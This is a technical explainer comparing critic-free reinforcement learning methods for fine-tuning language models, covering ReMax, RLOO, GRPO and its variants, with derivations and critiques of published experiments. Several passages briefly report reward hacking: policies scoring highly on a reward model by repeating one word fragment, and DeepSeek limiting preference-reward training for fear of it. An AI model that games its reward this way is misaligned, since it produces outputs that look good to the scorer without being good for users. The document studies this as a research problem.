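| Policy | yes | 16 | 112 GB |
| Critic | yes | 16 | 112 GB |
| Reference policy | no | 2 | 14 GB |
| Reward model | no | 2 | 14 GB |
| Total | | | 252 GB |

The total excludes the intermediate results that each network stores while it processes text, which grow with the batch size and the length of the completions. The critic accounts for 44% of the total, and the other three models would need 140 GB without it. ReMax and RLOO replace the critic's predictions with extra samples to save this memory and simplify the training loop.

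The critic's share of memory depends heavily on its size relative to the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy had 175 billion parameters, which take 2,800 GB at 16 bytes each, and the reference policy adds 350 GB. The 6-billion-parameter critic needed 96 GB, about 3% of the total. Saving memory is a strong reason to drop a critic as large as the policy, but the argument for dropping one this small relative to the policy has to be based on the quality of its predictions.

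## ReMax and RLOO, which replace the value network with extra samples

PPO trains a critic to predict how well the policy will do on a prompt. ReMax (2023) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which was applied to preference fine-tuning in 2024, instead estimate this by having the policy answer the prompt again and scoring the extra answer. Generating that answer takes time, but it removes the need to store and train a second large network. Both methods treat the completion as a single action, give every token in it the same weight, and never bootstrap.

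### The greedy completion as a baseline

In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue that PPO is built for difficulties that preference fine-tuning doesn't have. In a game such as StarCraft II, playing another round is slow, the same move can have different results, and rewards arrive throughout. In preference fine-tuning, generating another completion is quick, appending a token has only one possible result, and the reward comes once, at the end. For a given prompt, all the randomness in the reward therefore comes from the policy's sampling.

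For each prompt, the policy writes two completions. It samples one in the usual way and writes the other greedily, which means taking the most probable token at every step. The reward model scores both, and the gradient estimate is

[ r(x, y) − r(x, y_greedy) ] ∇log π(y | x)

where y is the sampled completion. If it scores 0.5 and the greedy one scores 2, the centred reward is −1.5 and the update makes the sampled completion less likely. The trainer uses the greedy completion only for its score. The greedy completion changes as the policy changes, but for a given policy it depends only on the prompt, so the baseline is independent of the sampled completion and the estimator is unbiased.

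Scores can vary widely between prompts. In one mini-batch with Llama-2-7B, Li and colleagues saw scores from −14.25 to 7.25, and after a full epoch of training the range was still −8.125 to 7.56. They attribute much of this spread to the prompts, since a request for a short story about a best friend and a question about the capital of New Zealand have different score distributions. Subtracting a running average over all prompts leaves those differences in place, whereas subtracting the score of a greedy completion of the same prompt removes the offset specific to that prompt.

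One can work out the variance exactly when there are only two possible completions. Let the better one score r₁ and the other r₂, and let p be the probability that the policy picks the better one. For any baseline b that depends only on the prompt, the variance of the gradient for the log-odds is

p(1 − p)(b − b*)², where b* = (1 − p) r₁ + p r₂

The greedy baseline is r₁ if p is above 0.5 and r₂ if p is below 0.5. Either way, it differs from b* by less than the gap between the two scores. Without a baseline, b is zero, so it differs from b* by the full value of b*, which includes any offset common to both scores.

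Li and colleagues prove for this case, with positive scores, that ReMax has a lower variance than REINFORCE without a baseline if p is below 0.5 + 0.5 r₂/(r₁ − r₂). (Their printed formula has r₁ in the numerator, which would make the condition true for every p.) With scores of 11 and 10 the bound is 5.5, so the condition always holds. With scores close to 1 and 0 the bound is close to 0.5, and ReMax has the higher variance once the policy clearly favours the better completion. They suggest this may be useful, because slower progress at that stage may keep the policy from over-optimising the reward model. This argument seems weak, because noise in the gradient doesn't steer the policy away from degenerate answers as a KL penalty does.

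The proof does not extend to real completions, which have an enormous number of possible actions. For Llama-2-7B, the ReMax paper tracked the norm of the gradient (its overall size) because measuring the variance would have meant storing many gradients. The norm stayed low and stable under both ReMax and PPO. This is consistent with low variance, since noisy gradients tend to be large, but the norm also depends on the scale of the rewards.

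### What ReMax saves

Li and colleagues measured memory and speed on Llama-2-7B with a critic of the same size, using A800 GPUs with 80 GB each. The critic and everything needed to train it took 46% of PPO's memory, close to the 44% estimated by counting bytes per parameter. The reward model took only 4%. PPO fit on four of these GPUs only with offloading, which moves the optimiser's running averages off the GPU and slows training. ReMax fit without offloading.

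| GPUs | Method | Offloading | Largest batch | Generation time | Update time | One epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | PPO | yes | 112 | 4.7 s | 24.6 s | 2.9 h |
| 4 | ReMax | yes | 152 | 10.4 s | 14.0 s | 2.0 h |
| 4 | ReMax | no | 96 | 9.2 s | 4.0 s | 1.8 h |
| 1 | PPO | yes | 30 | 5.2 s | 30.4 s | 12.8 h |
| 1 | ReMax | yes | 38 | 11.0 s | 16.7 s | 9.1 h |

ReMax's headline speed-up of 1.6 over PPO compares PPO with offloading to ReMax without it. Someone with exactly four such GPUs would see that gain. When both methods use offloading, the speed-up is 1.45 on four GPUs and 1.4 on one.

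ReMax generates two completions per prompt and trains one network, whereas PPO generates one and trains two. At equal batch sizes, ReMax is therefore faster only if generating a completion takes less time than updating a network on it. Generation was faster than updating in these runs, where the completions were 512 tokens long. If completions are long enough that generation becomes slower than updating, ReMax still saves memory but is no longer faster.

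ReMax produced models of about the same quality as PPO. The preference data came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues (HH), in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 compared each trained model with its supervised starting point on 805 prompts. ReMax won 81.4% of the comparisons, PPO 78.3% and DPO 68.3%. ReMax's 3.1-point lead over PPO is about one and a half standard errors if one treats the two win rates as independent, so it could easily be chance.

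Li and colleagues also applied ReMax to Mistral-7B, using a 13-billion-parameter reward model trained on preferences. Training on 20,000 prompts raised Mistral's win rate against an older OpenAI model from 92.78% to 94.78%, which they reported as a record for open 7B models at the time. With 40,000 prompts from the same source, the win rate fell to 92.80%, a sign of over-optimisation. They did not run PPO on Mistral, and they acknowledge that PPO might do as well with more tuning and computing power than they had.

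### The leave-one-out baseline

ReMax pays for a greedy completion and then learns nothing from it directly. RLOO instead samples k completions of the same prompt, updates on all of them, and uses each as part of the baseline for the others. Ahmadian and colleagues took the estimator from a 2019 workshop paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling. If the completions have rewards R₁ to R_k, the advantage of completion i is

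A_i = R_i − (1/(k − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} R_j

and the gradient estimate is the average of A_i ∇log π(y_i | x) over the k completions. Here R is the KL-shaped reward. The policy samples the completions independently, and the baseline for completion i leaves out its own reward, so the estimator is unbiased.

The formula simplifies. Let R̄ be the mean of all k rewards. The rewards other than R_i add up to kR̄ − R_i, so

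A_i = R_i − (kR̄ − R_i)/(k − 1) = (k/(k − 1)) (R_i − R̄)

The leave-one-out advantage is thus the reward minus the group's mean, multiplied by k/(k − 1). With four completions that score 2, 1, 0 and 1, the group mean is 1 and the factor is 4/3:

| Reward | Mean of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | Reward minus group mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 4/3 | −4/3 | −1 |
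| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The update makes the first completion more likely and the third less likely, and has no direct effect on the other two. Adding 10 to all four rewards would not change the update.

Subtracting the plain group mean instead of the leave-one-out mean only shrinks the gradient, and the Adam optimiser largely cancels this because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Grouping the completions by prompt therefore matters much more than leaving one out. GRPO also subtracts the group mean, but it then divides by the group's standard deviation, which matters more.

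The baseline is itself a noisy estimate, and one can calculate how much noise it adds. If the rewards for a prompt have variance σ², R_i contributes σ² and the mean of the other k − 1 rewards contributes σ²/(k − 1). The two are independent, so the variance of the advantage is

σ² + σ²/(k − 1) = σ² k/(k − 1)

This is 2σ² for k = 2, 1.33σ² for k = 4 and 1.14σ² for k = 8. Knowing the expected reward exactly would reduce it to σ², so beyond four completions a better baseline helps little.

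ReMax's baseline has no sampling noise, because the policy and prompt determine the greedy completion. But that completion's reward may differ from the expected reward by d. The average squared advantage is then σ² + d², compared with 2σ² for RLOO with two completions. By this measure, ReMax is better when the greedy completion scores within one standard deviation of the average.

The gradient's variance also depends on how the advantage varies together with ∇log π. In the two-completion case, the results are:

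| Probability of the better completion | Scores | No baseline | Greedy (ReMax) | Exact expected reward | Leave-one-out, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 and 0 | 0.0384 | 0.0864 | 0.0096 | 0.0624 |
| 0.6 | 11 and 10 | 26.0 | 0.0864 | 0.0096 | 0.0624 |
| 0.9 | 1 and 0 | 0.0009 | 0.0729 | 0.0576 | 0.0369 |
| 0.9 | 11 and 10 | 9.2 | 0.0729 | 0.0576 | 0.0369 |

ReMax and RLOO both generate two completions here, but RLOO has lower variance, partly because it averages the gradients of both completions. This averaging takes more computation in the update. At p = 0.9, it gives RLOO lower variance than even a single-completion estimate that uses the exact expected reward as its baseline.

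With k = 2, the whole estimate reduces to

½ (R₁ − R₂) [ ∇log π(y₁ | x) − ∇log π(y₂ | x) ]

Ahmadian and colleagues point out that RLOO resembles contrastive losses, which raise the log-probability of a preferred completion and lower that of a rejected one. RLOO does this in proportion to the difference in reward, so two completions with nearly equal rewards barely change the policy. DPO uses the same two gradients but weights them by how badly the policy misorders the completions.

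With k = 4 completions per prompt, RLOO requires four times as much generation as PPO if the number of prompts per batch stays the same. If the number of completions per batch stays the same instead, RLOO requires no more generation than PPO, but each batch covers only a quarter as many prompts. InstructGPT's PPO run already generated roughly eight completions for each prompt, so sampling several of them in the same batch would have provided a leave-one-out baseline without any additional generation.

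### Taking PPO apart

To find out which parts of PPO are necessary for preference fine-tuning, Ahmadian and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on the Reddit summarisation data (TL;DR) and both Pythia-6.9B and Meta's Llama-7B on the HH dialogues. The reward always came from a model trained on human comparisons.

On Llama-7B, they first varied λ, which sets how far PPO relies on observed reward instead of the critic's predictions. They tested values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1, and reward rose with each increase. This fits their argument against bootstrapping, but it may also reflect a poor critic, and they do not report how accurate their critic was or what they initialised it from.

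They then turned off clipping for both the policy and the critic, and learning did not suffer. Removing the importance ratio as well raised the reward slightly, if anything. When clipping was on, it affected less than 5% of the loss per batch on average for every combination of model and dataset. They made only two gradient steps on each batch, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, so the policy could drift only a little from the one that generated the data. The finding therefore applies to training that is nearly on-policy, and someone who makes four passes over each batch may still need clipping.

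With λ = 1, no clipping and no ratio, PPO becomes what they call vanilla policy gradient, which still has a critic but uses it only as a baseline for each token. They compared this with PPO, REINFORCE with a running average as its baseline, RLOO, DPO, and RAFT, which samples k completions and fine-tunes on the one with the highest reward. They used GPT-4 to compare the outputs with the datasets' own completions, which were reference summaries for TL;DR and human-preferred answers for HH. The last column gives the average length of the Llama models' answers.

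| Method | TL;DR win rate, % | HH (Pythia) win rate, % | HH (Llama) win rate, % | Tokens, HH (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 | 60.6 |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 | 58.6 |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 73.2 | 42.1 | 63.3 | 62.4 |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 72.1 | 37.7 | 58.4 | 52.8 |
| REINFORCE, running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 | 47.2 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 | 39.1 |
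| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 | 16.5 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 | 104.4 |

RLOO with k = 4 beat PPO by 10.3, 14.5 and 32.1 points, and the rows between them split this gap into three steps. Switching from PPO to vanilla policy gradient, which keeps the critic, added 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points. Replacing the critic with a running average added 0.3, 1.5 and 3.0 points, gains small enough to be due to chance, since a win rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Switching from the running average to RLOO with k = 4 added another 7.2, 5.8 and 8.8 points.

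These results are therefore good evidence that the critic was unnecessary as a baseline here, but they don't show that it was harmful in that role. In the last step, RLOO had a better baseline but also seems to have trained on more completions, because the experimenters fixed the number of steps and sampled k completions for each prompt. Raising k from 2 to 4 increased the average win rate only from 61.3% to 61.9%, and it lowered the win rate on HH with Pythia.

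The comparison with RAFT is cleaner because both methods sampled the same number of completions. RLOO scored higher in all six pairings, by up to 9.9 points. RAFT uses the reward only to pick the best completion and discards the others, which also makes it sensitive to ranking errors. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's reward fell far more than RLOO's. Independent noise makes RLOO's gradient more variable but leaves its average unchanged, whereas in RAFT it can change which completion the policy imitates. But a real reward model also makes systematic errors, such as overrating a certain style, and neither method averages those out.

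### Does a pre-trained start keep the variance low?

Ahmadian and colleagues attribute their results to the policy's starting point, claiming that fine-tuning leaves only a few likely tokens at each step. In their supervised Llama-7B, they found that the most probable token had about 60% of the probability at each step after the first token of an answer, and the top 16 tokens, out of a vocabulary of 32,000, had more than 90%.

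This shows that the effective number of choices per token is small, but not that the gradient has low variance. If the top token had probability 0.6 at each of 50 steps, even the greedy completion would have a probability of only about 8 × 10⁻¹², so the policy would almost never write the same answer twice. The gradient's variance depends on how much the rewards of those different answers vary and how they relate to ∇log π. Ahmadian and colleagues did not measure this variance directly.

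Li and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They agree that REINFORCE worked on small language models but argue that its variance becomes a problem in large ones, and they designed ReMax to reduce it. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the variance that worried Li and colleagues comes largely from reward scales that differ between prompts, and even a crude baseline removes part of it. The version of REINFORCE that beat PPO had such a baseline. The further gains from RLOO suggest that reducing variance was still useful, as long as it introduced no bias.

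The experiments also tested the argument only on short answers. All runs used 2023 models and 512-token contexts, and the Llama models' answers averaged at most about 100 tokens.

### How strong was the PPO baseline?

The PPO-trained Llama gave answers of 16.5 tokens on average, about a quarter as long as RLOO's. When asked why it hurts to stretch too hard, it answered, "Stretching too hard can cause muscle soreness or injury." The RLOO model gave a similar answer, then explained the cause and advised stretching gradually. For these dialogues, GPT-4 was told to choose the more helpful response, which put answers of one short sentence at a disadvantage.

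On this task, sorting the seven methods other than DPO from shortest to longest answers also sorts them from lowest to highest win rate, except that the top two are swapped. Longer answers may have been better, and GPT-4 may also have favoured length for its own sake. No human judged the outputs, and the paper acknowledges that GPT-4's verdicts weren't checked against human preferences. The 32-point gap is therefore the hardest result in the table to interpret.

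The tuning was also limited. The experimenters tried two learning rates for PPO, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, and three for RLOO. They chose 10⁻⁶ for every method, the lowest value in both searches, so a lower one might have worked better. They also don't report the λ used for PPO in the final comparison. Even with the customary 0.95, the advantage estimates for the first tokens of a 50-token answer would have depended largely on the critic.

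Results from other groups suggest that PPO can do better on this kind of data. In the ReMax experiments, which used HH dialogues with the slightly newer Llama-2-7B, PPO beat DPO by 10 points. Here it lost to DPO by 30 points on Llama and 10 on Pythia. The two studies used different test prompts and opponents, so their win rates aren't directly comparable, but such a large reversal in the ranking of the two methods suggests that PPO was working better in the ReMax experiments. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* also found PPO slightly ahead of DPO on several benchmarks, and *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* reproduced OpenAI's summarisation results with Pythia models.

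These objections apply less to the TL;DR result, where PPO was only 3.1 points behind REINFORCE and both methods learned something useful. In 2024, that result supported the claim that a much simpler method matched PPO on short completions. The stronger claim, that PPO is the wrong tool for preference fine-tuning, relied heavily on runs in which PPO performed unusually badly.

### A broader comparison in 2025

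Researchers sympathetic to Ahmadian and colleagues' conclusion also criticized them for tuning too little. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025), an industry-track paper at EMNLP, compared methods from across the field in more than 3,500 training runs. The abstract gives the number of algorithms as seventeen, but the table of win rates lists eighteen. The policy was a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the reward model learned from preferences was the same size, and the tasks were again TL;DR and HH. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model then compared each trained policy with its supervised starting point on 200 prompts.

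| Method | TL;DR win rate, % | HH win rate, % |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| REINFORCE, no baseline | 64 | 67 |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 69 | 69 |
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO | 69 | 69 |

REINFORCE with a baseline beat PPO by 11 points on one task and 10 on the other, a little over two standard errors in each case. This agrees with the 2024 ranking of PPO below REINFORCE, though PPO did not collapse as it had on Llama. The comparison didn't include ReMax or RLOO. GRPO, the method tested that is most similar to RLOO, did well on both tasks.

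For each algorithm, Spangher and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the strength of the KL penalty and one setting specific to that algorithm, trying three values of each. For PPO, the third setting was the sampling temperature, which controls how random the policy's choices are. They did not tune λ, the clipping range, the critic's learning rate or the number of passes over a batch, which are the settings that distinguish PPO from REINFORCE. They did try lower learning rates than the 2024 study. PPO did best at 10⁻⁷ on HH and 10⁻⁶ on TL;DR, and both versions of REINFORCE did best at 10⁻⁷ throughout. These values may not transfer to Ahmadian and colleagues' larger models, but they add to the suspicion that the earlier search did not include low enough learning rates.

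The judge is another source of doubt. Spangher and colleagues put its accuracy at 70%. If its mistakes were random, even a perfect model could not have a win rate above 70%, yet GRPO's was 75%. Either these comparisons were easier than the ones used to measure the judge's accuracy, or its mistakes systematically favoured some of the trained models. The second possibility is a concern because the judge and the reward model belong to the same family. Some policies had also learned to exploit the reward model, earning high scores while repeating the same output. In one example, the output is a single word fragment written over and over.

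Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested whether training on the HH data changes a model's hidden associations between African American English and personality traits. They trained Llama 3 8B with RLOO, using k = 4 and a preference reward model, and compared it with DPO and a related method called ORPO. They did not run PPO. None of the three methods changed these associations much.

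## GRPO and the effect of normalising within a group

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples several completions of each prompt, as RLOO does, and subtracts the group's average reward from each completion's reward. It divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and uses the result in PPO's clipped objective. DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it for the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). According to a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, policy gradients without a critic now dominate practice. Most research on GRPO's normalisation uses verifiable rewards, and some of its conclusions change when the reward comes from a preference model.

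### One GRPO update

The current policy, which becomes π_old for the updates that follow, writes G completions of a prompt, and each receives a reward r_i. The advantage of completion i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the G rewards. Every token of the completion gets this same advantage. The trainer then maximises the average over the group of

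(1/|y_i|) Σ_t [ min( ρ_{i,t} A_i, clip(ρ_{i,t}, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A_i ) − β D_{i,t} ]

Here |y_i| is the number of tokens in the completion, ρ_{i,t} is PPO's importance ratio for one token, and D_{i,t} estimates the KL divergence from the reference policy at that token.

GRPO therefore scores completions the way a bandit method does, with one number for the whole text, but corrects for old data and clips one token at a time. Two tokens of the same completion always have the same advantage, yet one may have reached the clipping limit while the other still receives updates. In *DeepSeekMath* this made no difference, because the policy took only one update per batch and every ratio was exactly 1. *DeepSeek-R1* reports sixteen updates from each set of 8,192 completions and, in the first training stage of R1, a clipping range of ε = 10. The lower limit is then −9, which no ratio can reach, and a token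 with a positive advantage stops receiving updates only when it has become eleven times as likely as before. (The formula in that paper has one ratio for the whole completion, a choice that matters more in online training with many updates per batch.)

PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps it as a separate term, so the group's mean and standard deviation depend only on the scores. With u = π_ref/π for the sampled token, the estimate is

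D = u − log u − 1

If the policy gives a token probability 0.3 and the reference policy gives it 0.2, D is about 0.07. If the probabilities are swapped, D is about 0.09, whereas PPO would add a small bonus to the reward. The estimate is never negative, and its average over the policy's own tokens is the KL divergence. Both DeepSeek papers call it unbiased, which is true of its value. But differentiating D with the sampled tokens held fixed gives (1 − u) ∇log π, whose average is the gradient of KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence in the opposite direction. The two gradients nearly agree when the policy is close to the reference.

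### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping the critic

*DeepSeekMath* gives the usual argument for dropping the critic, which is that doing so saves memory and computation. It adds that a critic that is accurate at every token is hard to train when the reward model scores only the last one. It also argues that comparing completions of the same prompt suits reward models, because they are trained on such comparisons.

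For each question, the training run sampled 64 completions of up to 1,024 tokens. Training raised accuracy from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the harder MATH set. In this first test of GRPO, the reward came from a network trained to judge maths solutions, so it was neither a preference reward nor strictly verifiable.

*DeepSeek-R1* argues that a partial answer is a poor guide to the final reward in long completions, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens and often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier. It also argues that PPO's KL penalty may discourage long answers, because it is applied at each token and adds up over the completion.

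DeepSeek also compared PPO and GRPO on MATH, using a model with 16 billion parameters, of which 2.4 billion are used for each token. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the default in most open-source code, but came close to it at λ = 1, where the critic serves only as a baseline. Ahmadian and colleagues had also found that high λ worked better, in their case with preference rewards and much shorter answers. The result supports the suspicion that bootstrapping causes much of PPO's trouble on language tasks. It also weakens the claim that GRPO learns better than PPO. GRPO's remaining advantages are mainly that it uses fewer computing resources and has fewer settings to tune.

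### What the division throws away

Suppose two prompts have four completions each, and the rewards for the second prompt are one hundredth of those for the first:

| Rewards | Standard deviation | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0, 1 | 0.71 | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 | 1.33, 0, −1.33, 0 |
| 0.02, 0.01, 0, 0.01 | 0.0071 | 1.41, 0, −1.41, 0 | 0.013, 0, −0.013, 0 |

RLOO makes a hundred times smaller an adjustment for the second prompt, while GRPO treats the two alike.

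If the rewards come from a preference model, dividing by the group's standard deviation discards information. Reward models are trained so that the difference between two scores represents log-odds. A difference of 2 means that a labeller would prefer the first completion about 88% of the time, and a difference of 0.02 means 50.5%. Subtracting the group mean loses nothing because the zero point is arbitrary, but the comparisons determine the scale. When the completions in a group have nearly equal scores, the remaining differences may be mostly error, and GRPO scales that error up to a full-strength update. Random errors cancel out over many prompts, but a small, consistent bias toward some phrasing would not, and GRPO would amplify it on the prompts where the completions otherwise hardly differ.

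Dividing the reward by the standard deviation also changes the relative strength of the KL penalty. If β stays fixed, the division shifts the balance between reward and penalty exactly as if the reward were unchanged and β were multiplied by the standard deviation. In the example, the penalty is a hundred times weaker relative to the reward on the second prompt. The policy is therefore most free to drift from the reference on prompts where the reward model's scores differ least between responses.

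Normalising within a group keeps the size of the updates steady when one reward model has a wider range of scores than another. But dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole batch would do this too, without changing the relative weight of the prompts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, note that reinforcement learning code usually normalises over the batch.

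How much harm the division does with preference rewards is still unclear. GRPO did well in Spangher and colleagues' comparison, which used a preference reward model, so the amplified noise cannot have ruined training there. A run with RLOO would have shown the effect of the division more directly. In the second reinforcement learning stage of *DeepSeek-R1*, which lasted 1,700 steps, DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only for the last 400, because longer training on them risked reward hacking, in which the policy finds outputs that score well without being good. The preferences behind the helpfulness scores came from another language model, which judged 66,000 pairs. The paper does not examine whether the normalisation contributed to the risk of reward hacking.

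### Easy and hard prompts under verifiable rewards

When a checker gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the standard deviation depends only on how many answers were right. If k of G completions are right, it is

s = √(k(G − k)) / G

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out what this does to the update. They set aside clipping, the KL term and the division by length. The right completions have advantage (G − k)/(Gs) and the wrong ones −k/(Gs). Averaging A_i ∇log π over the group gives

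[ k(G − k)/(G² s) ] × (mean ∇log π of the right completions − mean ∇log π of the wrong ones)

Since k(G − k)/G² is s², the factor in front is simply s. Without the division it would be s². For a group of eight:

| Right answers | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Factor with the division | Factor without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
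| 4 | 1 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 or 8 | – | – | 0 | 0 |

An evenly split group has the largest weight with or without division by the standard deviation, but the division narrows the gap. A group with one right answer in eight has 66% of the weight of an even split with the division, and 44% without it. Liu and colleagues call this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions a difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, attributes it to such prompts getting larger advantages than evenly split ones. This is true only of the rarer outcome in the group. The more common outcome gets a smaller advantage, and the average squared advantage is 1 in every group with mixed rewards.

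The bias can also be described as a change of objective. If p is the chance of a right answer to a prompt, then in the limit of large groups GRPO maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p over prompts instead of the average of p. An increase of one percentage point is then worth 2.3 times as much at p = 0.05 as at p = 0.5. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with known solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that dividing by the group's standard deviation raises the share of the gradient on extreme prompts from 13.9% to 24.7%. In their simulation of 6,000 prompts, each reduced to a single adjustable probability, GRPO improved the hardest prompts, while training without the division stalled on them. Someone who wants a model to solve hard problems may well prefer GRPO's objective.

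That defence depends on a reliable checker. If the checker is reliable, one right answer among eight is a rare success worth learning from. With preference scores, however, a small standard deviation usually means that the reward model barely distinguishes between the answers, whether the prompt is easy or hard.

### When all the rewards are equal

If the completions in a group are all right or all wrong, the numerator and denominator of the advantage are both zero. Trainers set the advantage to zero, and the group contributes only its KL term. Removing the division doesn't help, because the centred rewards are still zero.

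If the policy answers a question correctly with probability p, a group of G completions will be all correct or all wrong with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a question with a 5% success rate, this is 66% with eight completions. Bay and Yearick put the figure at 44% across Big-Math, so nearly half the groups would take time to generate but provide no training signal about correctness. Larger groups make this less common, but hard questions need many more completions. To get 95% of the average gradient that a very large group would give, a question with even odds needs 11 completions and one with a 5% success rate needs 69.

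DAPO, a 2025 variant of GRPO, keeps sampling prompts and discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward. In the version used in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), every remaining group has at least one right and one wrong answer. This fills the batch with useful groups but requires generating more answers.

Preference scores are continuous, so exact ties are very unlikely and a filter for them would remove almost nothing. Groups that would have zero advantages under a checker instead have tiny differences in score, which dividing by the standard deviation enlarges. Something similar can happen when a verifiable reward has a second component. *EFRame* (2025) describes a reward that combines correctness with a bonus for short answers. If all the answers are wrong, only the bonus varies, and the shortest wrong answer receives a large positive advantage. With four wrong answers and bonuses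 of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0.01, the advantages are again 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0.

### The length bias and Dr. GRPO

GRPO's objective also contains the factor 1/|y_i|, which averages over the tokens of each completion. Before clipping takes effect, the gradient for a completion is

(A_i/|y_i|) ∇log π(y_i | x)

This is REINFORCE with A_i/|y_i| in place of the advantage. If two wrong answers both have advantage −1, but one has 100 tokens and the other has 1,000, then A_i/|y_i| is −0.01 for the short answer and −0.001 for the long one. The update therefore penalises the short answer more, favouring long wrong answers over short ones. Among right answers, short ones gain more.

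Liu and colleagues argue that this accounts for part of the growth in answer length during training, which many researchers had taken as a sign that reasoning was developing. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also attributes the growth to the wrong answers. In its experiments, a model trained on right and wrong answers wrote longer outputs than one trained only on right answers. Liu and colleagues also found the problem outside GRPO. All five open-source PPO implementations they examined divided the loss by the length of the answer, although the original PPO objective does not.

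Their correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. In code, the trainer divides by a constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by the actual length. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group mean, which is RLOO's up to a constant factor. DAPO changes the averaging in a different way:

| | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by the group's standard deviation | yes | no | yes |
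| Divides each token's term by | the length of its completion | a constant | the total tokens in the group |
| Groups with equal rewards | kept, no reward signal | kept, no reward signal | discarded |

DAPO's averaging gives every token in a group the same weight, which removes the length bias between completions of one prompt. But tokens from prompts with long completions still get less weight than tokens from prompts with short ones.

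To test Dr. GRPO, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths questions with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising. After the reward began to level off, they kept lengthening under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO was about as accurate as GRPO and its wrong answers were substantially shorter, so the main gain was in using fewer tokens. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions at once, the comparison shows little about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation alone. Judging from the formula, the length factor is the likely cause of the longer answers.

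These runs had no KL penalty, which Liu and colleagues consider unnecessary with a reliable checker. The length bias works the same way for any reward, so with a preference model, dividing by length should reduce the per-token penalty on long completions that score below the group's average. Whether answers become longer would also depend on the KL penalty and on how the reward model scores length.

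### Reward variance and the speed of learning

When the rewards in a group are nearly equal, the policy's completions for that prompt may all score about the same, though the group is only a small sample of them. The reward variance is the variance of r(x, y) over the completions y that the policy would write for a prompt x. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when this variance is low, however accurately the reward model ranks the completions.

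This variance is easy to confuse with that of the gradient estimate, which a baseline reduces. With two equally likely completions, as in the earlier example, the two variances behave quite differently:

| Scores | Baseline | Reward variance | True gradient | Variance of the gradient estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 11 and 10 | none | 0.25 | 0.25 | 27.5625 |
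| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0 | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 | 0 |

In the last row the gradient estimate is exact, but the gradient is a hundred times smaller than in the other rows because the expected reward hardly changes when the policy does. More samples or a better baseline would not speed up learning, because they only reduce the variance that comes from the estimator. The low reward variance that makes the gradient small depends on both the reward model and the policy.

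Razin and colleagues' theorem, which assumes exact gradients and very small steps, gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount. This minimum scales as the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum tenfold.

They trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO and preference rewards on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general requests. A strong reward model called ArmoRM stood in for human judgement. One training reward compressed ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, so it ranked every pair correctly but had a variance of only 0.11. It improved the policy more slowly than a learned reward model that ranked just 66% of the policy's own pairs correctly but had a variance of 0.63. Even ArmoRM's original scores, with a variance of 0.26, did worse than a learned reward model in the first couple of epochs. But with longer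 training, the true reward of policies trained on the learned models levelled off sooner and could fall. A public reward model with the highest variance of the four they tried, but low accuracy, produced the largest rise in its own score without a matching rise in ArmoRM's.

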